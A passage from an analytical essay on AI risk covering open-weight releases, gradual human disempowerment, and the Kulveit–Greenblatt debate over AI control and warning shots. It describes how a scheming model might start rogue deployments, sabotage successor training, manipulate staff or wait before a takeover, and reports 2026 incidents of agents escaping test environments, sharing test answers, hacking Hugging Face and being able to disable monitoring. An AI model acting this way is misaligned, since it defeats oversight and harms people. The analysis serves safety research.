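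*L* + *G*/2

Doubling *G* from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. With less computing power, *L* would probably rise as well. But the formula holds only if nobody else publishes a better model in the meantime, and the rule doesn't stop American companies from doing so. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is only about three months behind the best Chinese one, so American releases would limit how far the lag could grow.

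The companies' own commercial interests may matter as much as the chips. According to @IT, RedMonk found that developers now tend to wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons are increasingly commercial. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to K2. If open models stop paying for themselves, developers could stop releasing them even without a safety rule. But China supports open-weight developers through an $8 billion state fund and other means, and 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed a letter opposing American restrictions on open models.

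### People who release agents on purpose

Most writing about open weights concerns misuse, in which a person directs the model to do harm. In a loss of control, the model acts outside anyone's direction. A model inside a company would usually have to escape to do this, but an open-weight model would not. Bengio and colleagues observe in the Singapore Consensus that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents.

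Someone could download a capable model, connect it to software that lets it act on its own, give it an open-ended goal and leave it running. As long as that person pays for the computing, they can end the experiment by stopping payment. But an agent that earns enough to cover its computing costs can keep running after its owner loses interest, and one that earns more can pay for a second copy. Bengio and colleagues cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs that agents can already pursue goals with a high degree of autonomy, and even earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. They report credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace".

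This is far from a takeover. According to the same document, AI systems' current capabilities are insufficient for a loss of control, and research on self-copying and resistance to shutdown is early evidence about separate abilities. A self-funding agent also needs someone to sell it computing power, and a hosting company can close its account. The comparison with an invasive species is still apt in one respect, because a population spread over many hosts and countries is not easy to stop even if a single agent may be, particularly if admirers restart the copies that others shut down.

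A developer's internal safeguards would not apply, because someone has already put the weights elsewhere, legally and perhaps with good intentions. The model doesn't have to be scheming, either. It may still be doing exactly what its owner asked long after the owner has stopped paying attention.

### Scarce hardware, better defences and a closed frontier

The most practical reply from people who give priority to the leading developer is that weights are useless without hardware. Kimi K3 needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for serving it uses 64 or more specialised chips. Mozilla describes this as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below, so the lag for an ordinary holder is longer than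 four months. Hardware also limits how many copies a holder can run. A hobbyist with one server could not run anything like the tens of thousands of research agents that work at Anthropic.

The need for hardware is a real obstacle to running a very large number of agents, but a weak one to a single serious attack. Models that run on a single chip will improve, and people without chips can rent them. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that in June 2026 use of the top Chinese developers' models tripled in a month on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach models on other companies' computers. Hosting companies could monitor such use and cut customers off, which would restore some of the control the developer gave up. But they would have to do so consistently, since a customer refused by one host can try another, and a government or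 large company with its own data centre needs no host.

Another reply is that stronger closed models will help defenders before open ones help attackers. A lag of four to seven months in open models' hacking ability gives software companies that long to find and fix flaws with better tools than most attackers have. The AI Security Institute warns that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time. Zhang doubts that defenders will keep up, because an attacker needs only one flaw they have missed. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts tended to expect attackers to benefit more in the short term.

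Open weights can also help defenders, as they did when agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It turned to GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which had no such restrictions. A head start for defenders therefore depends on companies giving them access to models that will do the work, rather than on containment. Even with that access, patching software does not protect against biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues want societies to prepare for misuse in general, because nobody can rely on prevention once the weights are public. Semafor's columnist reaches a similar conclusion and considers a ban on open models unenforceable.

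The most important reply in defence of the lab-centred view is that the first AI able to automate research will probably be closed. A developer that keeps control of it would then have some months to repair software and prepare other defences before a comparable model becomes public. The length of this lag is only one of the factors that determine how much of the total risk falls within those months.

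The argument is right about the order of events, but the benefit it promises depends on work outside the company. Hospitals have to install the repairs, laboratories have to screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and governments have to decide what people may publish. A method for making advanced AI safe also helps only if the people who train or alter open models choose to apply it. A developer that had flawless security but told nobody about its progress would get through the closed months safely and leave everyone else unprepared for what followed.

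### Greenblatt's objection to publishing the weights

Leading advocates of control take open release seriously. Jan Kulveit's *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* argues that control might prevent the accidents that would move society to act. In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt, one of those advocates, asked whether someone with that view should also favour publishing the weights of artificial general intelligence. He meant systems that work autonomously, can acquire money and power, and may be able to automate whole fields of research, but are not much more capable than that.

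He accepted that there is a coherent case for publication, since the resulting havoc might persuade the world to treat AI more carefully and outsiders could study the models. But he expected a very large number of deaths, and thought these losses would make humanity easier for AI to overpower. He also argued that once anyone can download an AI capable of automating AI research, slowing down "is unlikely to be viable". A government can negotiate a pause with a handful of companies, but would have far more trouble finding every group with the weights and enough chips. Even if the disaster convinced the public that AI needed more care, the public might have few options left.

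His argument also applies to the misalignment cycle, in which a flawed model helps to build a flawed successor. While only a few companies have models that can do this, their internal safeguards can cover most of the places where the cycle might start. Once the weights are published, it could start in any organisation with enough computing power, including those that removed the safeguards to make the model work faster. Greenblatt can therefore put control research first and oppose open release of such a model without contradicting himself, since the months in which control could help depend on the weights staying closed.

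## Gradual loss of human influence without scheming

People could also lose control while every AI system does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have mostly served people because they depended on people's work and participation. AI that is cheaper and better than people at almost everything would end that dependence. Institutions would then have less reason to do what people want, and people would have fewer ways to compel them. If the argument is right, people could end up permanently powerless even if a developer had perfect security.

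### Why institutions have needed people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote or decide what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A factory owner who treats workers badly may face a strike, and a government that ruins its taxpayers has less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, adds in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people also have influence through the threat of force. Even dictators have had to keep people alive and fit to work and fight, and to worry about revolts.

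Competition would drive the change in the economy. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The owner has known the staff for years and doesn't want to replace them, but a rival brings in robots and AI agents and sells cheaper hammers. Most customers just want a cheap hammer, so the owner has to automate too or close. If this happens in every industry, people lose the power to strike and their wages, and with their wages much of their say as consumers over what companies make.

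States would need people less too. Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens because "we pay taxes and we fight for the states in the military". A government that taxes AI companies and relies on automated police and weapons could do without its citizens' taxes and military service. Kulveit compares such a government to today's oil states, which tend to be authoritarian. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. It also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The comparison better supports a narrower worry, that a state can look after its citizens and still give them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found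 oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and nobody knows how its institutions would fare if it didn't.

The protection has been less obvious in culture. Ideas that killed their followers or made them unproductive tended to disappear with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point, though it is sceptical of most of the argument. Once AI does the work, a belief can spread even if it ruins the people who hold it. AI systems could also become people's main source of entertainment and company, and so shape what people want.

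Losses in one of these areas would make the others harder to defend. Suppose voters in the hammer manufacturer's country demand a law to protect human jobs. The automated companies have grown rich and spend some of their money lobbying and advertising against it. The government gets most of its revenue from those companies' profits, so the law would shrink the government's budget. Voters get much of their news and conversation from AI systems, which makes it harder for them to organise against the companies and the state that run those systems. If the law fails, the companies grow richer, and the next campaign is harder to win.

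Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that people might eventually lack the resources to survive. These last steps need more support than the earlier ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment. The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. A society that has handed over its work to AI but can still change the rules has taken a risk that may never lead to harm.

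### Nothing for a monitor to catch

According to Mowshowitz, the scenario doesn't require the AIs to be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand their instructions, revolt, or collude against people. Safeguards against scheming are meant to detect roughly these things.

Suppose a city council starts using AI for planning decisions. In the first year, the AI drafts each decision and a planning officer checks and signs it. By the third year, the drafts are so good that officers read only the appeals. By the sixth, the AI also prepares the development plans that councillors choose between. The council votes for each change, and each saves money and shortens the wait for a permit.

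A security team that checked this system every year would find nothing wrong. The AI never exceeds its permissions, the logs are accurate, and a red team can't get it to sabotage anything. Councillors can still switch it off, but they no longer employ anyone who could do its work, and they have never seen the plans it left out.

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Benjamin Boudreaux of the research organisation RAND describes how people can lose influence over decisions. Automation can remove them from a decision, or an AI can in effect become a member of the group that decides. An AI can also control the agenda by choosing which options people see, which Boudreaux considers the most subtle route because people don't know what they are missing. If a model advising a city council hid a plan for its own benefit, a monitor might catch it. But even an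 honest model has to leave some plans out, since it can't show councillors every possible one, and over many years its choices could shape the city more than theirs do.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could lose influence even without competition, to a single AI whose only aim is their welfare. Removing people's power to overrule the AI may reduce their welfare very little. Control research could help more in this case, because the AI would be working to weaken human oversight and a monitor might notice.

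Kulveit and colleagues suggest mostly political remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight of key decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and faster and more representative democratic procedures. They stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. A developer's security team could do little about these remedies, though its product designers might help. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, wants developers and deployers to build "strategic friction" into AI systems, so that work stops at set points until a person has dealt with it. She hopes this would keep people attentive and preserve their skills. Mowshowitz doubts that human oversight would last, because people who slow the work down or argue with a more capable AI are likely to lose their jobs. Customers could also switch to a supplier whose product has less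 friction.

### Cowen's case for checks and balances

In an early response, Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen praises the argument but rejects it. He asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with many systems keeping one another in check. He points out that any individual is already helpless against a society united against them, but that societies hardly ever unite like this. Chinese and American AIs seem unlikely to collude, so he sees no reason to expect AIs to unite against people. He thinks a serious model of worldwide collusion would point to "checks and balances forever".

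Mowshowitz replies that the argument is about companies, states and people who fail to cooperate, not ones who collude. They compete, and each hands more to AI because the others do. He is right, and this weakens Cowen's main point. Competition has protected individuals partly because they have something to offer. A mistreated worker can move to another employer who needs the labour, but having many employers doesn't help if none of them needs it.

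Mowshowitz argues that no single group of humans was ever in control, but that human preferences, though weighted very unequally, shaped events because institutions needed people to cooperate. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions a related assumption in the argument for gradual disempowerment, that institutions currently serve people well enough for them to notice and correct mistakes. If institutions already serve people badly, AI has less to take away, but the remedies are also less promising because they rely on those same institutions.

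Cowen's point about ownership is harder to rebut. Mowshowitz says people will often let their AIs act alone, because an AI that has to wait for its owner loses to one that doesn't. This is a good reason to expect owners to stop managing their AIs, but a weaker reason to expect them to give up ownership. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a person can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the money.

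### Whether AI advisers would warn people

If AI systems are honest and serve their users well, people could ask them where growing reliance on AI is leading. An AI adviser might warn a city council that in ten years it will be unable to run its own planning department, and suggest remedies. In the online discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ryan Greenblatt says he is sceptical that people would lose their influence in this way if developers could cheaply make each AI do what its user intends. An AI that served one person faithfully would presumably also protect that person's influence.

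David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the discussion of Mowshowitz's essay that even perfectly faithful advisers might not solve problems that require many people to act together. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate peace, but they might also invent more elaborate threats or advise the weaker states to reject any deal that could leave them powerless later. Duvenaud isn't sure of his answer. He thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter at once, which nobody has tested.

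People may also not want the advice. One commenter on the paper proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", according to which an AI that satisfies foolish preferences won't make anyone wiser. Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. A leader with the best AI adviser might be no more willing to ask. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines companies that stop selling frank AI because it makes them look bad, and governments that prefer AI that flatters their motives. The essay describes this scenario as more convincing than its author expected but still unlikely. Developers need AI to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check.

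Another commenter argues that ignoring advice would cause only a limited loss. People who listen can save, invest and defend themselves as well as any rival, so they keep roughly the share of influence they started with. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future might fall a hundredfold and then stabilise. That would still be an enormous loss, and most people would have lost nearly everything, but it would not be the complete loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Those who listened could also try to persuade the others.

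Relying on an adviser can itself be costly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who takes advice from an AI over time, and measures the loss at time *t* as

*Dis*(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)]

*V*(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the adviser. E[*V*(*t*)] is how well they can expect to achieve those goals after following its advice up to time *t*. A positive result means that the adviser has left the person worse off by their original standards, and a good adviser can make it negative. In the model, the person's goals stay the same, but their fallback, which is what they could still achieve if they ignored the adviser, gets worse as the adviser's influence grows.

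The model therefore gives a reason not to rely completely on even good advice, since a person may later need to do without it. It covers only one person and leaves out changes in what that person wants, which are central to the cultural part of the argument.

### Whether owners and voters would keep their power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the strongest case that someone would stay in charge. It argues that people may stop earning wages, but the income from AI still has to go to somebody, by default the people who own the machines. AI can invest that money for them. If AIs earn their own money, governments can tax it at more than 50% and give it to people. Consumers with money will still decide which culture sells. The heads of a few governments and AI companies would have honest AI to warn them if they were about to lose power, and there are few enough of them to reach an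 agreement.

On this view, most people might lose their influence while a small group kept it, and the essay considers such a concentration of power a serious danger. It concedes that everyone could lose power even if AI is aligned, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

In reply, Kulveit questions whether formal power would remain real power. Property has value only while a state enforces ownership, so people who live entirely on investments depend heavily on the state. The essay's author answers that property has always depended on the state. That is true, but workers who lose their investments can still fall back on wages, which they could not do if no employer needed them. Another participant adds that owning shares in general may not be enough. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had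 no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice from an AI.

Some arithmetic shows how people could grow richer and lose influence together. Suppose people direct a share *s* of all wealth, which grows at a yearly rate *g*. AI systems reinvest the rest with nobody directing them or spending the returns, and it grows at a faster rate *k*. After *t* years, people's share is

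*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* / [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *k*)^*t*]

If people start with 90% of the wealth, and their wealth grows 5% a year while the rest grows 25%, then after 30 years they are more than four times as rich but direct less than 5% of the total. Their smaller share matters most for things in fixed supply. Duvenaud compares people to monkeys living in a forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives and even investments, but the city's residents keep bidding more for the land, and eventually the monkeys can't afford to stay. The calculation assumes that a large amount of wealth is no longer under any person's direction, which is what the sceptics doubt. A tax on the faster-growing wealth would slow the decline in people's share, provided the state still wanted to collect it.

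Kulveit's other example is the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs duties in the king's name since about the thirteenth century. At first the king had a large say in what they collected and could spend the money, but today he has almost no control over either. Kulveit expects AIs that work for an institution to serve its interests in much the same way, while the people nominally in charge approve what the institution does. If a government's AIs served one person, such as the president, the result would be closer to a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects the state and its citizens to resist that.

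A commenter objects that kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up power partly because they knew this. The objection matters for AI control because if AIs could displace the powerful only by force or the threat of it, the danger would be an ordinary takeover, and safeguards against scheming would apply. Still, the kings' formal authority didn't save them once others had the money and soldiers.

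Democratic politics might also intervene. A critic in the discussion of the paper asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues for its AIs. The critic thinks the argument becomes much weaker if AIs don't lie flagrantly, no powerful society gives AIs strong property rights before it can trust them, and there is no all-consuming war. One author mostly agrees, but expects opposition to AI rights to fail first, perhaps because people will have AI friends and partners.

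The objections are stronger against the claim that everyone loses power than against the claim that most people do. Control research would prevent neither outcome. A small group of owners with reliably obedient AI does not need a scheming model to disempower most people, and better control over its models would strengthen its position.

### What researchers have measured

The largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It counts a person as disempowered in a situation if their beliefs are inaccurate, or if their value judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, the study mainly measured a conversation's potential to distort the person's beliefs, value judgements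 or actions. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated this potential in the rest from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

| Kind of distortion | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that a conspiracy is watching the user | 0.076% of conversations | 0.048% |
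| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide who is right or wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make most of their decisions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column includes conversations with moderate or severe potential. In some of them, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to say so. Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

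About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Among conversations that users chose to rate, such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, or people may have come to trust AI more.

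This is weak evidence about whether society as a whole is losing influence. Someone can understand the world perfectly, act on their own values and still have no job and no say in how their country is run. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that Kulveit's scenario is a more permanent and structural form of disempowerment, and two of them, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the paper that describes it. The study even found the least distortion in software development, where AI may be taking over work fastest. The researchers suggest one possible link between distortion and society's loss of influence, which is that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win while their work reflects their members' values less and less, important work could drift away from what people want.

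Users in the study gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers also did not consistently give such responses lower scores. This is some evidence against the hope that people will choose AI that tells them unwelcome truths, though a good rating just after a conversation may not predict which adviser someone would choose for a serious decision.

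Other researchers have proposed ways to measure influence in organisations. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) want governments and companies to track how many members of decision-making groups are human. They also want organisations to assess whether they could return decisions to people, which requires keeping enough expertise. Boudreaux suggests recording how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI has authority over.

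These records would be useful but could be hard to interpret. If planning officers once rejected one draft in ten and now reject one in a hundred, the AI may have improved, or the officers may have stopped reading. A council could find out which by planting a few bad drafts, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for AI developers. It could also run the department without AI for a week each year, which would show directly whether it could still reverse its decision.

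Nobody appears to have a measure of human influence across a whole society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but only as a conceptual shorthand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military AI, and warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority.

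Current estimates of the danger are opinions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One respondent put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if AI development continues as it is and 5% with practical safeguards, citing gradual disempowerment and the permanent entrenchment of particular values. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues gives about 40% for gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power, and 20% for takeover by a scheming AI, or 10% with measures such as AI control. These two people estimated different things, and neither person's figures come from a model or data.

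Someone convinced by the argument could still put other work first. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process leaves time to understand and respond to it, probably with help from better AI, whereas a takeover may leave none. Mowshowitz answers that "gradual" could mean just a few years, and that some steps, such as making very capable AI available to everyone, can't be undone. Duvenaud himself says that work on sudden betrayal by AI is still underfunded, and that researchers know much less about how to counter gradual disempowerment.

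### The same pressure inside a developer

Mowshowitz divides the problem into two phases. People first have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and then have to stay in charge of aligned AI that is far more capable than they are. A commenter on his essay warns against expecting these phases to come in order, because the pressures of the second already affect people working on the first. For example, some people building AI feel a patriotic duty to win a race against other countries, and may overestimate how much control they have over what they are doing.

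An AI developer faces much the same pressure as the hammer manufacturer, since human review and decisions slow its research and a rival may not wait for them. The developer can therefore hand its research over to AI agents through authorised steps that each make sense, as at the city council. A research director who picks one of five experiments an agent proposed still makes the decision, but doesn't see the experiments the agent rejected.

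Inside a developer, however, a gradual loss of human influence can make a sudden one more likely, because weaker human review helps a scheming model. One of the paper's authors says a large part of the reason to study gradual disempowerment is that it could raise the risk of a takeover, as races between developers do. A control evaluation can estimate how well a company's current reviewers and monitors would catch a schemer, but it can't stop the company from cutting reviewers next year.

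Developers have some advantages over a whole economy. They keep detailed records of what their agents do, so they could measure how often people overrule the agents. They could also keep enough experienced researchers to carry on if they had to withdraw the agents, as Moon and Boudreaux advise. A few executives could reverse the handoff at their company, whereas nobody has the authority to reverse automation across an economy. But a company that did this alone would risk losing its lead to a competitor.

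## Whether containment in the lab weakens society's response

Governments could ease that competitive pressure by slowing every developer at once. A harmful but survivable incident, known as a warning shot, could persuade them to act. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025), Kulveit argued that AI control could prevent the warning shots society most needs. If he is right, a developer's effective safeguards could put everyone else in more danger.

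### A dam that holds only small floods

Kulveit considers two cases. If developers are aligning their models reasonably well, control makes little difference. If they are failing, some models will misbehave, and his argument about those models runs as follows:

- Society already has many ways to resist a single agent that tries to take over. It is not easy to overthrow the Chinese government, for example.
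- Society would therefore have stopped most of the misaligned AIs that control would stop.
- When society stops an AI, the public sees the damage and may demand action. When a company stops one, the public may hear only that its safety systems worked as designed.
- Control is least likely to hold against the most capable AIs, so the worst cases remain, and society meets them with less warning.

He compares control to a dam that can hold back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses by the river. When the big flood comes, it destroys more than it would have without the dam, and the dam may burst and make the flood worse.

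Kulveit describes all this as mostly a guess. He also exempts ways of confining an AI that are based on formal methods or theory, because he thinks they are more likely to keep working as AIs become more capable.

### What a hidden saboteur would show the public

Ryan Greenblatt answered in the comments that the worry is plausible, but that he doubts control does more harm than good. His main reply is that a capable misaligned model might start a rogue deployment, meaning copies of itself that run without the developer's knowledge or safeguards. It might sabotage alignment research or the training of later models, manipulate people to make a takeover easier, or escape and attempt a takeover once its chances were good.

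Of these, only an escape could alarm the public more if the company missed it at the start than if the company caught it immediately. Nobody outside the company would see a model tamper with its successor's training, so if the company missed the tampering, nobody would catch it.

Greenblatt also describes the case that would best support Kulveit's argument. A weak AI escapes and tries to take over despite having almost no chance, and the obvious damage it does causes a much stronger reaction than an attempted escape would. He thinks this is unlikely, because an AI that wanted power and planned well would wait. He doesn't expect AIs to kill people openly until they have a plausible chance of winning, and by then a warning would come too late.

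Greenblatt also argues that it would be surprising if the best way to get evidence of misbehaviour were to avoid looking for it, especially as some control methods search for sabotage after it has happened. He adds that control prevents some disasters. If a rogue deployment had wide permissions and a large share of the company's computing power, continuing alignment research would not rescue the company. He says he would be much less keen on control if evidence were its only benefit.

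Kulveit expects incidents to range smoothly from small to large. He thinks seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, so even quite clever AIs will make mistakes that people notice. He would like those mistakes to come from weaker systems, but control stops the clumsy attempts, so the ones that get through come from sneakier and more capable models. He also distrusts Greenblatt's method of listing the ways things could go wrong and reasoning from the list.

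Greenblatt has the stronger argument about sabotage, because society cannot resist something it never sees. Kulveit's case applies mainly to escapes and other open misbehaviour by fairly weak models. Greenblatt concedes a little on escapes, since he thinks preventing them is not an especially high priority for control in relatively desperate situations.

The size of the trade-off depends on how many warnings control removes. Let *R* be the chance of catastrophe with neither control nor a warning. A timely warning shot comes with probability *w*, and the response to it removes a share *e* of the risk. Control prevents a share *c* of catastrophes directly, but changes the probability of an effective warning from *w* to *v*. Then

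risk without control = *R*(1 − *we*)

risk with control = *R*(1 − *c*)(1 − *ve*)

Suppose *w* is 50% and *e* is 40%. If control removes every warning, so that *v* is zero, it has to prevent more than 20% of catastrophes to be worthwhile. If *v* is 30%, because the public hears about some of the attempts that companies stop, it has to prevent only about 9%. Greenblatt roughly holds that *v* is at least as large as *w*. If so, any direct protection is a gain. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the formula doesn't count the harm a warning shot would do to people.

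### The people in the houses

Another commenter objected on moral grounds, saying that it seems "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. The commenter accepted that preventing a smaller disaster might sometimes be wrong if doing so made extinction more likely. But someone who plans around the mistakes they expect other people to make can easily justify almost anything.

Kulveit answered that he does not advocate deliberately creating warning shots. The commenter hadn't accused him of that, and restated the objection using the dam analogy. In the analogy, a flood is coming and several houses already stand by the river, but someone who could protect them declines because other people might later build there too.

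Kulveit's answer addresses causing harm but not whether it is acceptable to let harm happen, which probably depends on who is deciding. A researcher who works on alignment because control seems counterproductive has not abandoned any particular person. But a developer that leaves its own model poorly guarded, hoping an accident will teach the public something, is responsible for the people the model hurts. The argument is therefore more useful as advice about which research to fund than as advice to a company about its safeguards.

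### Who learns of the attempt

Much of the disagreement is about who gets the evidence that control helps produce. Kulveit asked Greenblatt whom he meant by "we" when he wrote about getting this evidence, since a company's safety team and the public are very different audiences. Greenblatt agreed that by "we caught" he had meant the AI company.

Kulveit draws an analogy to aviation, where experts often knew about a problem but governments acted only after people had died. Accidents led to public regulation, so safety no longer depended on which companies chose to fix a fault. His example from AI is Sydney, a chatbot persona that alarmed people outside the labs and attracted admirers who wanted to free it. He guesses that proper control measures would have prevented all of that. Greenblatt doubts that Sydney had much effect on society.

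Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected that catching a model misbehaving would make a shutdown far more likely, but Kulveit doesn't expect a company to shut down even if it finds its new model running a rogue deployment. One commenter pointed to a statement of OpenAI's principles that seems to allow the company to keep using a misaligned model internally under tight constraints. Control makes this choice easier because good safeguards give a company a reason to think it can continue.

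### Where the line of defence should run

Control puts the main line of defence between the AI and the company's staff. Kulveit expects this line to fail gradually, without any break-in, as staff have long and meaningful conversations with their internal models about alignment and the companies become "somewhat aligned to their AIs". A line of defence between the labs and the rest of the world may then matter more.

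Greenblatt sees no reason why control researchers couldn't study whether AIs are leading people astray in harmful ways, and he thinks they could readily improve on current practice. Kulveit replied that this would not be easy to evaluate. It is hardest where the model knows more than the staff, who may have no independent way to tell good advice from bad. In the Anthropic trial, people usually picked the option that agents had secretly been told to favour, which suggests that AIs can lead people astray. But the trial tested particular choices, not what people believed after months of working with a model.

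Kulveit doesn't spell out what the outer line would consist of. Obvious parts would be reporting duties, outside inspectors with their own access, and a government that can halt a model. These could still work if everyone at the company had come to trust the model too much. But inspectors see less than staff do, and a sabotaged successor might look normal to them. They may also take advice from AI, perhaps from a public version of the model they are inspecting.

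Containment in the lab and society's response can't replace each other. If misaligned models mostly sabotage research in secret, containment matters more, because people outside the lab wouldn't see the danger. If the models mostly win people over, containment is weaker than it looks, because the people who operate it are under the models' influence.

### The 2026 incidents as a partial test

The break-outs of 2026 are the first real test of these expectations. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face went public first, without knowing who had attacked it, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether OpenAI deserves credit for coming forward or did so because investigators were about to find out, and, if the latter, how many similar events nobody has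 heard about.

OpenAI kept quiet in at least one case. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that the company's agents made about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki in May and June, where they swapped answers to test questions and ways to get out of their test environments. Someone on OpenAI's network looked at the site on 21 June, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI acknowledged the episode about eleven weeks later, a day after outside researchers published it. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in research publications. This is close to what Kulveit predicted, although the motive may have been habit more than concealment.

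California alleges that OpenAI had made 27 loss-of-control incidents public but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested this claim, and most of the incidents were presumably not successful attacks.

The attack on Hugging Face did alarm public officials. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes letters that the leaders of a House subcommittee and fifteen Republican state attorneys general sent OpenAI on 3 August, and asks why earlier incidents had drawn so little reaction. The table compares two of those earlier incidents with later ones.

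| Incident | Effect outside the company | Who made it public | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker uses Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | Theft of hundreds of millions of records | Outside security firms | Little |
| Claude Mythos Preview gets out of its test environment, disclosed in April 2026 | Posts on public web pages | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Little |
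| OpenAI's agents take over a wiki, May and June 2026 | Thousands of posts on a dormant site | Outside researchers | OpenAI promises a disclosure framework |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in and theft of credentials | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Official inquiries, a lawsuit and a bill in Congress |
| OpenAI finds that internal agents could disable monitoring, disclosed in October 2026 | None reported | OpenAI | California cites it in its lawsuit |

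Kulveit can point out that the strongest response followed the incident in which safeguards failed and an outside victim spoke up. If OpenAI had been running its current monitors and stopped the agents in time, the public might have heard no more about the July incident than it heard in June about the wiki. The Mythos case also fits his argument, since Anthropic disclosed it and hardly anyone reacted.

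The Mexican case fits his argument less well. It did far more damage than the attack on Hugging Face but drew little response, perhaps because a person had directed it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July incidents drew attention partly because the companies themselves stressed their importance. Kulveit had expected the companies to sanitise their message, but they did the opposite, at least after the first few days. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, noted the "innocuous title" of the company's first statement, but by August OpenAI was calling the incident a warning shot "for us and for the world".

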